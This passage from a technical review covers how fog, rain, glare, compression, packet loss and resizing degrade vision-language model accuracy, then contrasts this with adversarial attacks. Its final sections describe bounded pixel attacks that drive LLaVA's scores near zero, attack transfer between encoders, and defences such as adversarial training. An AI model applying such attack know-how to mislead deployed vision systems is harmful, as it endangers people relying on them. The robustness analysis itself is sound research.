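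Weather reports give visibility rather than *β*. Visibility is the distance at which the contrast between a black object and the horizon falls to a fixed threshold, often 2%. For a visibility *V*, exp(−*βV*) = 0.02, so *β* = 3.91/*V*. At a visibility of 100 metres, *β* is about 0.039 per metre, and about 46% of the light from an object 20 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 14% from an object 50 metres away. Some weather services use a threshold of 5% instead, which gives a *β* of 0.030 per metre for the same reported visibility and raises those shares to 55% and 22%. Converting a reported visibility to *β* therefore requires knowing which threshold the local station uses.

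The table below applies the 2% definition to a man in a dark coat in front of a wall. In clear air, the coat has a brightness of 0.10 and the wall 0.40, on a scale where 1 is the brightest value the camera can record. The airlight has a brightness of 0.80 on the same scale.

| Distance | Share of light that arrives | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
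| 10 m | 68% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 20 m | 46% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 50 m | 14% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 100 m | 2% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The airlight brightens coat and wall equally, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to *t*. Software can stretch this contrast again, but doing so also amplifies the noise, and the airlight adds shot noise of its own. *The CCD Signal-to-Noise Equation*, a guide for astronomers, stresses that subtracting the average brightness of the night sky from an image does not remove the sky's noise, and the same applies to fog. If the brightest value corresponds to 2,500 electrons, coat and wall differ by 750 electrons in clear air, and the noise in a wall pixel is about 32 electrons. At 50 metres in the fog, the difference falls to 106 electrons and the noise rises to about 43.

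Lamps mounted on the camera do not solve the problem, because their light crosses the fog twice. Only 21% of it remains after travelling to an object 20 metres away and back, before counting losses at the object. The lamps also light up the fog directly in front of the lens.

#### Why a fog overlay is a poor substitute

Xie and colleagues imitate fog much as ImageNet-C does, by laying a random cloud pattern over the picture. Saxena and colleagues set the strength of their fog by opacity, at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. In the haze model, an even overlay replaces *t* with a single value for the whole image. A layer that lets 30% of the picture through is too thick for the man at 20 metres and too thin for the man at 50. The overlay therefore distorts how visibility falls with distance, which is what matters to a driver or a robot.

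The cloud pattern adds further errors because it draws light and dark patches across both near and far objects, whereas fog on a street usually has little visible texture and mainly removes edges. At night, the airlight also varies because every lamp has its own glow. An overlay also fades the noise already in the picture, but a real camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this question for models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They tested models on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on real photographs of streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then measured the correlation between the models' scores on the two kinds of image, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and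 0 means none.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All real conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reasonable substitute for real ones on average, but not for every condition. The average correlation may be inflated, because generally strong models tend to score well on both simulated and real images. The low correlation for night is unsurprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images brighter. It is harder to explain why simulated frost predicted scores in real fog better than simulated fog did. The correlations also show only whether the same models do well on both sets of images, not whether they lose as many points, and they may not carry over to VLMs.

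### Rain, snow, dirty lenses, glare and dust

Rain appears as streaks near the camera and as a veil farther away. A drop 2 millimetres wide falls at roughly 6.5 m/s, so it travels 11 centimetres during a 1/60-second exposure. Such a drop two metres from the camera at the crossing leaves a streak about 100 pixels long and 2 pixels wide. At 20 metres, the streak is 10 pixels long and only a fifth of a pixel wide, too thin to see by itself, but thousands of such streaks merge into a veil that resembles thin fog. Snowflakes are larger and fall more slowly, so they appear as spots or short dashes, and those close to the lens become large, soft discs.

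Xie and colleagues simulate rain with blurred lines and snow with a blurred layer of random specks. These patterns imitate falling rain and snow but leave out their effects on the street, such as headlights reflecting off the wet road and snow covering the lane markings.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a test of programs that count people in crowds, compares its simulated rain and snow with labelled photographs of real weather. It measures two image properties for each and accepts a severity level only if the results lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs. This rules out simulated weather that is far too weak or too strong but, as *CrowdCC* notes, does not show that models would rank in the same order in real rain as in simulated rain.

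Unlike falling rain, drops and dirt on the lens stay in the same place from frame to frame. They are also far out of focus. By the defocus formula, a speck on a protective window 5 millimetres in front of the lens spreads over about 770 pixels, a fifth of the frame. If the speck is 1 millimetre wide and the lens opening 2 millimetres, it blocks at most a quarter of the light to any pixel, so it leaves a soft shadow rather than a black spot. A water drop does more damage because it bends the light and smears or displaces whatever lies behind it.

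Glare arises when the sun or a headlight shines into the lens. Some pixels fill up completely and lose the detail they should have recorded. Light that bounces around inside the lens also spreads over other parts of the picture. It lowers contrast as fog does, but equally for near and far objects. Reducing the exposure recovers detail in some of the bright pixels but loses it in the dark ones. The sensor in the noise example, with a capacity of 10,000 electrons and a threshold of about 3.5, can record a brightness range of roughly 2,800 to 1 in one exposure. The range between a low sun and a coat in the shade is far larger.

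In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test VLMs on scenes that robots might face, and separate overexposure of the whole scene from overexposure of one region. The camera can correct an overexposed scene with a shorter exposure, but shortening the exposure for a single bright region darkens everything else. They also argue that standard software corruptions only partly reflect such physical conditions, and combine edited images with real photographs.

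Airborne dust follows the haze model with two changes. The airlight takes on the dust's colour, often brown, and the density varies along the line of sight, so *βd* becomes the sum of the densities over each metre of that line. Dust raised by a passing lorry can hide an object completely for a few seconds on an otherwise clear day, and a weather station's average visibility will not show this.

Local measurements can replace most of the assumed values in these examples:

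| Degradation | Cause | What it destroys in the image | How to estimate its strength on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Too few photons, and errors in the electronics | Faint texture and edges in dark areas | Subtract two pictures of a still scene at the darkest hour of use |
| Motion blur | Movement during the exposure | Detail along the direction of movement | Calculate *F* · *v* · *T*/*Z* with the exposure time the camera chooses at dusk |
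| Defocus | Objects too near or too far for the focus setting | Fine detail in every direction | Photograph a printed chart at the nearest and farthest distances that matter |
| Fog | Droplets that scatter light | Contrast, increasingly with distance | Find the farthest visible landmark, or take *β* = 3.91/*V* from a weather report |
| Rain and snow | Falling drops and flakes | Small areas nearby and contrast far away | Film a heavy shower or snowfall and count the frames in which streaks or flakes cover the object |
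| Drops and dirt on the lens | Spray, condensation, insects, mud | The same region in frame after frame | Look for areas that stay soft or dim while the scene behind them changes |
| Glare | Sun or lamps shining into the lens | All detail in full pixels and contrast around them | Count pixels at the maximum value when the sun is lowest in the view |
| Airborne dust | Traffic, wind, building work | Contrast and colour, in moving patches | Film passing vehicles on a dry day and time how long a landmark stays hidden |

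## Compression, transmission and resizing

The finished picture from the camera at the crossing has 3840×2160 pixels with three colour values each, or about 25 megabytes. Sending it over a mobile link at 5 megabits per second would take 40 seconds, so the camera has to compress it first. The deployer can usually choose the file format, the compression quality, the video bitrate and the part of the scene to send.

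### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG first separates brightness from colour. For a pixel with red, green and blue values *R*, *G* and *B*, the encoder computes the brightness

*Y* = 0.299*R* + 0.587*G* + 0.114*B*

and two more values for how far blue and red differ from it. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so most encoders store only one pair of colour values for each square of 2×2 pixels. This step, colour subsampling, halves the data. It also means that a distant red signal lamp one pixel wide shares its colour with three pixels of black housing and keeps only about a quarter of its redness. Many encoders let the deployer switch subsampling off, usually with a setting named 4:4:4.

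The encoder then cuts the brightness and colour data into blocks of 8×8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. The strength of each pattern is a coefficient:

*F*(*u*,*v*) = ¼ · *C*(*u*) · *C*(*v*) · Σₓ Σᵧ *f*(*x*,*y*) · cos((2*x*+1)*u*π/16) · cos((2*y*+1)*v*π/16)

Here *f*(*x*,*y*) is the value in column *x* and row *y*, minus 128. *C*(0) is 1/√2 and every other *C* is 1. *F*(0,0) gives the average of the block, and larger *u* and *v* correspond to finer patterns. At this point the decoder could still reverse the transform almost perfectly.

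Most of the remaining loss comes from quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and stores the result rounded to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same step. Suppose the coefficient for the broadest left-to-right pattern is 24. In the usual table for quality 50, its step is 11, so 24/11 = 2.18, which rounds to 2 and comes back as 22. At quality 10, the steps are five times as large, so 24/55 = 0.44 rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears. Fine patterns have larger steps than broad ones and usually disappear first. Long runs of zeros take up very little space, so the file shrinks. Programs number their quality settings differently, so a deployer should compare the tables or file sizes instead.

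A faint vertical edge through the middle of a block, with a step of 6 or 7 on the 255-level brightness scale, produces a coefficient of about 24. In the fog example, the contrast between the dark coat and the wall at 50 metres is close to this after the camera applies a typical tone curve. Compression at quality 50 softens the edge, and compression at quality 10 removes it from the block. Fog and compression together can therefore do more damage than separate tests of each would suggest.

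Strong quantisation also adds artefacts. Since the encoder rounds each block separately, neighbouring blocks may no longer match at their borders, and a grid of squares appears (blocking). Ripples also appear around sharp edges, such as those of letters (ringing). The encoder builds a sharp edge from many fine patterns that cancel each other out on the blank paper beside it, and when quantisation removes some of them, ripples remain. Ripples inside a small 6 can make it look like an 8.

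Saving a picture again at the same quality does little further harm if nothing has changed, because the coefficients are already multiples of their step sizes. Saving it at a different quality causes new rounding errors. If the picture is saved directly at quality 37, where the step is 15, the coefficient of 24 comes back as 30. If it is saved at quality 50 first, the coefficient becomes 22, and the second save at quality 37 turns it into 15, so the error is 9 instead of 6. Cropping or resizing between two saves shifts the block grid and has a similar effect on the whole picture. Using a high quality setting for the last save can't restore anything that an earlier save removed.

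### Video, lost packets and flipped bits

A video encoder also exploits the similarity between frames. It stores an occasional key frame whole, much as JPEG would, and builds the frames in between from their neighbours. For each block, it finds a similar area in a frame it has already encoded, stores the shift between the two, and compresses only the remaining difference. The wall behind the kerb takes very few bits because both the shift and the difference are small. But if a man steps in front of that wall in thick fog, the difference may also be small enough to round to zero, and the decoder may go on showing the empty wall.

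Prediction also spreads errors. If the network loses part of a key frame, the receiver builds the following frames on a damaged picture. At 30 frames per second with a key frame every two seconds, one lost packet can also damage the next 59 frames. A model that samples two frames per second would receive up to four damaged frames in a row, so the later frames cannot be used as an independent check on the first. More frequent key frames shorten the run of damaged frames but take up more of the bitrate.

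A flipped bit in a compressed file can be worse than a wrong pixel because encoders give common values shorter codes. Suppose A is 0, B is 10 and C is 11. The message ABAC becomes 010011. If interference flips the second bit, the decoder reads 000011, or AAAAC, and everything after the error moves by one place. In a JPEG file, such an error can displace or discolour the rest of the picture up to the next restart marker, if the encoder inserted any. ImageNet-C imitates bit errors with isolated wrong pixels, which resemble faults in raw data far more than faults in a compressed file. Internet connections normally detect and drop damaged packets, so deployers who use them mostly have to deal with lost packets.

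Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Chat with AI*, give a simple formula for the chance that a frame of *k* packets arrives complete at the first attempt when the network loses a share *p* of packets:

*P* = (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At 4,000 kilobits per second and 30 frames per second, an average frame fills about 12 packets of 1,400 bytes. If the network loses 1% of packets, 11% of frames arrive incomplete. At 400 kilobits per second, a frame needs only two packets, and 2% of frames arrive incomplete. These percentages assume that packets are lost independently, but losses on mobile networks often come in bursts.

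When a link weakens, the sender normally lowers the bitrate by using larger quantisation steps or fewer pixels. In *Artic*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong. They recorded the capacity of a commercial 5G network while carrying a phone, which was sending data at up to 5 megabits per second, into a lift. The capacity fell to 1.23 megabits per second within 1.5 seconds. When they replayed these network conditions with a video assistant, the sender took about 1.17 seconds to react, and the delay of a single frame rose to 1,389 milliseconds. The bitrate then dropped, the picture blurred and the assistant gave wrong answers. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, made the same mistakes on the same frames.

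### What compression costs the model

A low bitrate reduces accuracy much more on some questions than on others. In *Chat with AI*, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni answered 73% of questions correctly at 800 kilobits per second and only 33% at 400. But they built this test from questions that a model could answer on the original video but not at 200 kilobits per second. In an existing test with more general questions, only 8% of answers changed from right to wrong at that bitrate.

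Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, found an even smaller effect with H.264, a common video format. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 61.1% on the original videos to 60.2% on heavily compressed versions. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. Lee used a setting that aimed for constant quality and let the bitrate vary, whereas a weak link limits the bitrate, which lowers quality. Neither result can replace a test with the deployer's own questions and bitrates.

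Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison for still images in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*. They tested nine VLMs on over a million images compressed with 11 codecs (programs that compress and decompress images). They measured file size in bits per pixel; an uncompressed colour image has 24. The table shows results for the older Qwen-Chat-7B on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, and OCRBench, which tests reading and has a maximum score of 1,000.

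| Codec | How it works | Bits per pixel for a POPE score of about 82 | OCRBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Fixed rules | 0.27 | 311 at 0.62 bits per pixel |
| ELIC | Neural network trained to reproduce the pixels | 0.06 | 467 at 0.28, 336 at 0.12 |
| MS-ILLM | Neural network trained to produce realistic detail | 0.05 | 435 at 0.30, 289 at 0.15 |
| RDEIC | Image generator guided by the compressed data | 0.03 | 327 at 0.11, 166 at 0.03 |

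Models can still recognise objects at much stronger compression than they can read text. With JPEG, reading performance drops sharply at the lowest quality settings. From 0.62 to 0.53 bits per pixel, the file shrinks by about 15% while the OCRBench score falls by 44%, to 173. Zhang and colleagues used JPEG only at qualities 1, 3, 5 and 6, so these figures are of little use for predicting performance on a photograph saved at quality 80. The largest of three InternVL3 models did not consistently lose less performance than the smaller ones, so using a larger model does not reliably protect against compression.

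Generative codecs such as MS-ILLM and RDEIC do well on objects because they fill in plausible detail where the file holds too little. Deployers who need to read a dose or a number plate should be cautious about this. JPEG tends to smudge a digit it can't preserve, but a generative codec may replace it with a clear, wrong one, and neither the model nor a person checking the image would have any sign of the error.

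#### Codecs made for machine reading

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion*, designed a codec for VLMs called CoTAM. It runs the first three layers of a small vision encoder on the image to estimate which regions matter, then lowers, keeps or raises the number of bits each region gets. On six benchmarks, it matched ELIC's scores with 36% fewer bits on average. Encoding time rose only from 0.173 to 0.178 seconds.

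CoTAM also feeds extra information from the compressed file directly into the model's vision encoder. Deployers can do this with an open model they run themselves, but not with a commercial service that accepts only image files. Liu and colleagues also found that compression hurt object counting most, while recognition of large text and the general nature of a scene held up well. The result for large text is compatible with the poor OCRBench scores, since letters only a few pixels high can lose much less detail before they become illegible.

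Other designs use the question to allocate bits across the frame. In *Chat with AI*, a small model compares the user's words with each region of the frame, and the encoder quantises the best-matching regions more finely. With this method, accuracy fell only from 93% to 87% when the bitrate dropped from 800 to 400 kilobits per second. However, the system needs the question before it compresses the picture, so the detail needed to answer a later question, such as whether a car ran a red light, may already be lost.

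The camera can also run the vision encoder itself and send the resulting vectors instead of a picture. *Compressing AI Traffic* (2026) reports that accuracy on Video-MME, a test of video understanding, stayed within a few points of the original 74% even when compression made the vectors about 99% smaller. With all vectors set to zero, accuracy was 21%. But the 99% reduction is relative to the uncompressed vectors, which are very large. If each of the 784 visual tokens from an 896×896 image held 4,096 numbers of two bytes, they would take up 6.4 megabytes, and 1% of that is 64 kilobytes. An ordinary image of the same dimensions, compressed to 0.64 bits per pixel, would be the same size. It is therefore unclear whether this method saves any bandwidth over a good image codec.

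### What resizing removes

Resampling computes a new pixel grid from an old one. The simplest common method for values between pixels is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest. If a new pixel lies a fraction *a* of the way across and *b* of the way down between four old ones, its value is

(1−*a*)(1−*b*)*p*₀₀ + *a*(1−*b*)*p*₁₀ + (1−*a*)*b* *p*₀₁ + *ab* *p*₁₁

When software enlarges an image this way, it adds pixels but no detail. When it shrinks one, it uses only the four nearest pixels and ignores those in between, which can produce a false pattern called aliasing. If a distant railing has a bar every 2.2 pixels and the software keeps only every second pixel, the small picture shows a bar every 11 pixels. Good software prevents this by averaging over a wider area first, which turns the railing an even grey. In bilinear mode, Pillow widens the area when it shrinks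 an image, while OpenCV still uses only four pixels. A deployer who tests with one library and runs the other may therefore get different answers from the same file. Saxena and colleagues measured large drops in performance from resampling in *VLM-RobustBench*.

Even when resizing averages pixels correctly, it removes small details first. Shrinking the frame from 3840 to 1456 pixels wide reduces each dimension by a factor of 2.64. A large wall keeps its full contrast, but a letter stroke one pixel wide fills only 38% of a pixel after resizing and keeps at most 38% of its contrast, and a distant one-pixel lamp keeps about 14%. Faint strokes and lamps then disappear in the noise or in the next round of compression.

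How much an image shrinks depends on the model's design. A fixed-resolution encoder accepts only one size, such as the 336×336 pixels of LLaVA-1.5. Fitting the whole width of the camera's frame into that size reduces the man's height from 60 pixels to 5. Tiling cuts a large image into pieces of the size the encoder accepts and usually adds a small overview, which preserves detail but may cut an object in two. Encoders with dynamic resolution, such as Qwen3-VL's, accept images of different sizes but still have limits, especially for video, where many frames must fit within the available tokens. According to *Chat with AI*, existing systems process at most two frames per second and shrink each to 602,112 pixels or fewer. The man would then be about 16 pixels tall.

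#### Res-Bench

In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of image size directly. They collected 1,200 questions about sharp images, after discarding candidates that two strong models could both answer without the picture. They then shrank every image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer edge, and tested eight models on all 14,400 versions.

| Model | Method | 112 px | 448 px | 896 px | 1,344 px |
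|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not public | 42.0% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 42.3% | 51.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dynamic | 36.2% | 53.2% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| Kimi-VL | Dynamic | 36.9% | 51.2% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiling | 42.0% | 51.5% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Tiling | 40.3% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 55.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Tiling | 36.3% | 50.3% | 55.1% | 58.5% |
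| mPLUG-Owl3 | No dynamic resolution | 33.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% | 40.4% |

On average, most of the gain comes below 900 pixels, but the gain varies greatly between tasks. Straight lines fitted to the results rise by about 46 percentage points over the whole range for reading text, but by only about 2 for questions about the general scene. Accuracy on text actually rises steeply once the letters become legible, then levels off. The resolution at which this happens depends on the size of the letters, so 900 pixels is not a safe general minimum.

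Li and colleagues conclude that models with dynamic resolution are more accurate but less robust than those that use tiling. Their instability measure adds up all changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, up or down, so it also penalises a model for making good use of extra detail. MiniCPM-o-2.6 never lost accuracy as the images grew, but its total improvement, from 36.3% to 58.5%, gives it an instability score of 0.222, worse than LLaVA-OneVision's 0.159. The accuracy at each size is more useful to a deployer. Qwen2.5-VL is 6 points behind LLaVA-OneVision at 112 pixels, level with it at 336 and 6 points ahead at 1,344, so the better choice depends on the image sizes that the site produces.

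Another experiment added blank borders to images of 448 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.3% when the borders brought the image to 896 pixels, and fell to 52.5% at 1,344 pixels. The borders contain no information, so even a seemingly harmless preprocessing step can change accuracy by a few points. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may have different limits.

### Choosing between bandwidth, latency and accuracy

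Suppose the link at the crossing carries only 1.23 megabits per second, as in the lift, and the city accepts one second of transmission for each picture. If the model works with at most 1456×819 pixels, the camera has three main ways to spend that second:

| What the camera sends | Bits per pixel | Height of the man in the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| The whole frame at 3840×2160 | 0.15 | 23 pixels |
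| The whole frame, shrunk to 1456×819 | 1.03 | 23 pixels |
| A crop of the kerb at 1456×819 | 1.03 | 60 pixels |

The first option is inefficient because the camera uses bits to encode pixels that the service then discards. Shrinking the image first allows much gentler compression at the same file size. The crop goes further and keeps the man at his full height, but it leaves out the rest of the street. That is usually a good choice for a fixed question about a fixed place, but not for an open question such as "Is anything wrong here?"

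A voice assistant has much less time. Wu and colleagues put the limit for a fluent conversation at 300 milliseconds and the model's computing time at 232 milliseconds or more, which leaves at most 68 milliseconds for the network. At 1.23 megabits per second, that is enough to send about 10 kilobytes, or 0.07 bits per pixel for a 1456×819 image. Small print is unlikely to be legible at that level of compression. To read it, the assistant has to answer more slowly, use an earlier and sharper picture, or ask the user to move closer.

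Leaving some bandwidth unused can also help. In one example from *Artic*, the model's answers were already correct at 968 kilobits per second, so a higher bitrate would only have lengthened the queue when the link weakened. Wu and colleagues therefore stop raising the bitrate once the model is confident in its answers. Their full system, which also gives more bits to the regions that matter, improved accuracy by 15.12% and cut latency by 135 milliseconds compared with existing methods. However, a model may also be confident when it guesses from its language prior, so it is safer to set a minimum bitrate from tests with known answers.

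When the link can't carry even that minimum, the deployer can reduce the frame rate before the quality. At 400 kilobits per second, sending 30 frames per second leaves about 13 kilobits for each frame, while sending two leaves 200. The real gain is smaller than fifteenfold because the codec predicts less accurately between frames half a second apart. The slower stream has no spare frames to replace a lost one, but the remaining 28 would serve no other purpose if the model processes only two frames per second.

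## How natural degradation differs from an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack, unlike natural degradation, is a change to the input chosen to make the model fail. Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to either, so a supplier can truthfully call a model robust after testing it against only one.

### Average case and worst case

Let *s*(*x*) be 1 if the model correctly answers a question about the image *x*, and 0 if it does not. Natural robustness is the accuracy to expect over the degradations that actually occur:

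*R*ₙ = E[*s*(*c*(*x*))], with *c* drawn from *P*

E is the average over many images and their questions. *c* is a single degradation, such as light fog or a 10-pixel smear, and *c*(*x*) is the image after it. *P* is the mix of conditions at the site, including how often the image is not degraded. If a model is right 95% of the time in clear air and 40% in fog, and 2% of the hours are foggy, *R*ₙ is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40%, or 93.9%.

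Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains when an attacker may make the worst allowed change to every image:

*R*ₐ = E[min *s*(*x* + *δ*)], over all *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

Here *δ* is a list of changes, one for each colour value in the image, *δᵢ* is the change to value *i*, and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any value. Because of the minimum, one harmful *δ* is enough to count the image as a failure, even if almost every other *δ* is harmless. A common bound is 8/255, which lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The formula has no *P* because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random.

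A simplified model shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the direction of each error. Suppose the answer depends on a score that adds up *n* colour values with equal weights. Random errors of size *ε* partly cancel out, so they typically shift the score by *ε*√*n*. If all the errors push the score in the same direction, they shift it by *εn*, which is √*n* times as far. For an image of 336×336 pixels, which has 338,688 colour values, that is about 580 times as far. Real models are not simple sums, but they show a similar gap.

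Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an open VLM, with OpenAI's CLIP as its vision encoder. They scored its captions by their similarity to human-written ones. The score fell from 121.3 on ordinary photographs to 1.6 under their strongest attack at 8/255, and average accuracy on four sets of questions fell from 54.6% to zero. By contrast, moderate random noise barely affected the model's performance on unattacked images.

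Adversarial robustness guarantees natural robustness in the special case where a degradation never changes any colour value by more than *ε*. Accuracy under that degradation cannot be lower than *R*ₐ. Few degradations that matter are this mild. Even the lightest Gaussian noise in Saxena and colleagues' benchmark changes roughly one colour value in ten by more than 8/255. In the earlier example, fog brightens the dark coat 20 metres away by about 95 steps.

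### What differs in operation

| | Natural degradation | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Weather, optics, sensor, compression, resizing | A person who wants a wrong answer |
| Visibility to people | Usually visible, except when the service shrinks the image after upload | Often invisible if the changes are small |
| Frequency | Weather records and camera logs give an estimate | Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones |
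| Response to a defence | None, although conditions change with seasons, wear and software updates | The attacker can look for a way around it |
| Failures across a fleet | Together, when cameras share weather or settings | Together, when the attacker chooses and can reach the cameras |

A year without attacks is weak evidence that the next year will be free of them, because attackers may start as soon as they have something to gain. Fog records from the same year are a much better guide to the next year's fog, at least until the camera or the site changes.

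An attacker can also adapt to a defence, whereas fog does not change in response to a defogging program, so a successful test is weaker evidence that a defence against attacks will keep working. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to attacked images restored much of the plain CLIP model's performance, because the noise disturbed the precise pattern on which the attack depended. The similarity between the encoder's vectors for attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The defence still helped when the attack allowed for random noise, but it does not hold against an attacker who knows the whole system and adapts to it.

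An attack can spread between systems that share software. In the same study, images that the researchers altered to fool the plain CLIP model lowered its caption score to about 2, but a model with a very different encoder still scored about 110 on them. A fleet with several encoders would therefore have some protection against a reused image, though images made to fool one modified version of CLIP also cut the plain model's score to about 45. In thick fog, different encoders help less because the detail is missing from every camera's image.

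### Does one kind of robustness give the other?

The usual defence against attacks is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for a change within the bound that increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce the error on the changed image:

min over *θ* of E[max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)], with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

*L* measures the error of the model *f* against the correct answer *y*, and *θ* are the model's parameters. A model trained on such difficult images would plausibly also cope better with ordinary noise and fog.

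Early studies of image classifiers disagreed about whether adversarial training also helps with natural degradation. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) found that it did not help with ordinary distortions, and that training on ordinary distortions did not protect against attacks. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially in fog and at low contrast, but noted that two earlier studies using smaller images had reported improvements.

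*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) supports the method, reporting that ordinary adversarial training performed about as well on corruptions as AdvProp, a more complicated variant designed to improve accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. These results need not conflict, because the studies used different images and training methods, and an average over corruptions can hide large gains and losses on individual types.

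#### Results for vision-language models

*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) gives results by corruption type for LLaVA models with three different encoders. One uses plain CLIP. Another uses FARE, a version of CLIP given brief adversarial training designed to keep its vectors close to the original ones. The third, Robust-LLaVA-G, uses a larger encoder adversarially trained on a vast collection of web images. The table shows how much of its score each model lost between the lowest and highest of five corruption severities, both when captioning COCO photographs and when answering OKVQA questions, which require general knowledge as well as the image.

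| Corruption | Captions: plain CLIP | Captions: FARE | Captions: Robust-LLaVA-G | Questions: plain CLIP | Questions: Robust-LLaVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% | 7% | 17% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% | 16% | 43% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 25% | 9% | 11% |
| Motion blur | 22% | 61% | 40% | 11% | 18% |
| Defocus | 27% | 61% | 46% | 9% | 20% |
| Frosted glass | 59% | 70% | 49% | 36% | 22% |
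| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 28% | 17% | 18% |
| JPEG | 11% | 8% | 2% | 3% | 1% |

Robust-LLaVA-G lost less than plain CLIP on frosted glass and JPEG in both tasks, but much more in fog and at low contrast. Results for Gaussian noise were mixed. Malik and colleagues say their approach improves resilience to common corruptions. It does compared with FARE, which lost more than Robust-LLaVA-G on 14 of the 15 corruption types in the caption test, but Robust-LLaVA-G lost less than plain CLIP on only five of them.

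Even those five results may overstate the adversarially trained model's robustness, because they measure loss from the lowest severity instead of from the clean image. For example, a model that scores 100 on clean images, 60 at the lowest severity and 54 at the highest shows a loss of 10%, while one that scores 100, 95 and 76 shows a loss of 20% despite scoring higher at both severities. Robust-LLaVA-G's caption score was already lower on clean images, at 110 against 126 for plain CLIP.

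Adversarial training plausibly explains the pattern of gains and losses. Both adversarially trained encoders learned to withstand changes of up to 4/255, which is enough to erase an edge of 8 brightness steps by darkening one side and brightening the other. This training may therefore have taught them to ignore faint edges. In the earlier fog example, the edge between the man's coat and the wall 50 metres away was only 6 or 7 steps high, so such an encoder might discard the detail that the fog had left. JPEG errors are mostly small and scattered, so they more closely resemble the changes the encoders learned to ignore. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

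Protection against attacks can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In the 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, accuracy at reading text in undamaged photographs was 42.9% with plain CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with the encoder from Robust-LLaVA-G. A newer encoder, trained adversarially on image-text pairs but not further trained as a classifier, reached 42.3%. The corruption results in the table are for the older encoders and may not apply to this one.

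Deployers concerned only with natural degradation can choose training aimed at it. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover image information damaged by random noise and masking, and accuracy on corrupted images improved without adversarial training. Their corruption test included no attacks, so it does not show that the models would withstand one.

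### Borderline cases

Engineers sometimes search for the natural conditions in which a model performs worst, such as a particular combination of fog density and sun angle. This produces a worst case without an attacker. The result depends on whether the search looks for the single condition with the lowest average accuracy or the worst condition for each image. Suppose half the images fail only in fog and the other half only in rain. Accuracy is 50% in either kind of weather, but it falls to zero if the search picks the worse weather separately for each image. The "worst-case drop" that Saxena and colleagues report is for the worst single condition, because they average over all questions before taking the largest drop from a fixed list of corruptions.

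Such a search is a good way to find hazards, but the deployer still has to estimate how often each one occurs. A failure that needs the sun within one degree of the camera's line of sight may be possible for only a few minutes a year. Those minutes could still matter at a school crossing if they fall just before lessons begin.

An attacker can also exploit bad weather without altering the image. Suppose a warehouse camera detects 95% of intruders in clear air and 40% in fog, and fog is present 2% of the time. The camera would detect 93.9% of intruders who arrived at random, but only 40% of those who waited for fog. Because intruders can choose when to come, the frequency of fog no longer matters, and the operator should judge the camera by its accuracy in the worst weather an intruder could plausibly wait for. A limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, does not cover this attack because fog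 changes pixels by more than that.

Some papers use the word "adversarial" for tests that involve no attack. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates VLMs in "natural adversarial scenarios", although its full title describes the subject as natural semantic variation. "Natural adversarial" often refers to unaltered photographs selected because earlier models got them wrong. Accuracy on these photographs is lower than on typical images, but it doesn't measure a model's average accuracy under a site's conditions or its accuracy on inputs found by searching for its worst case.

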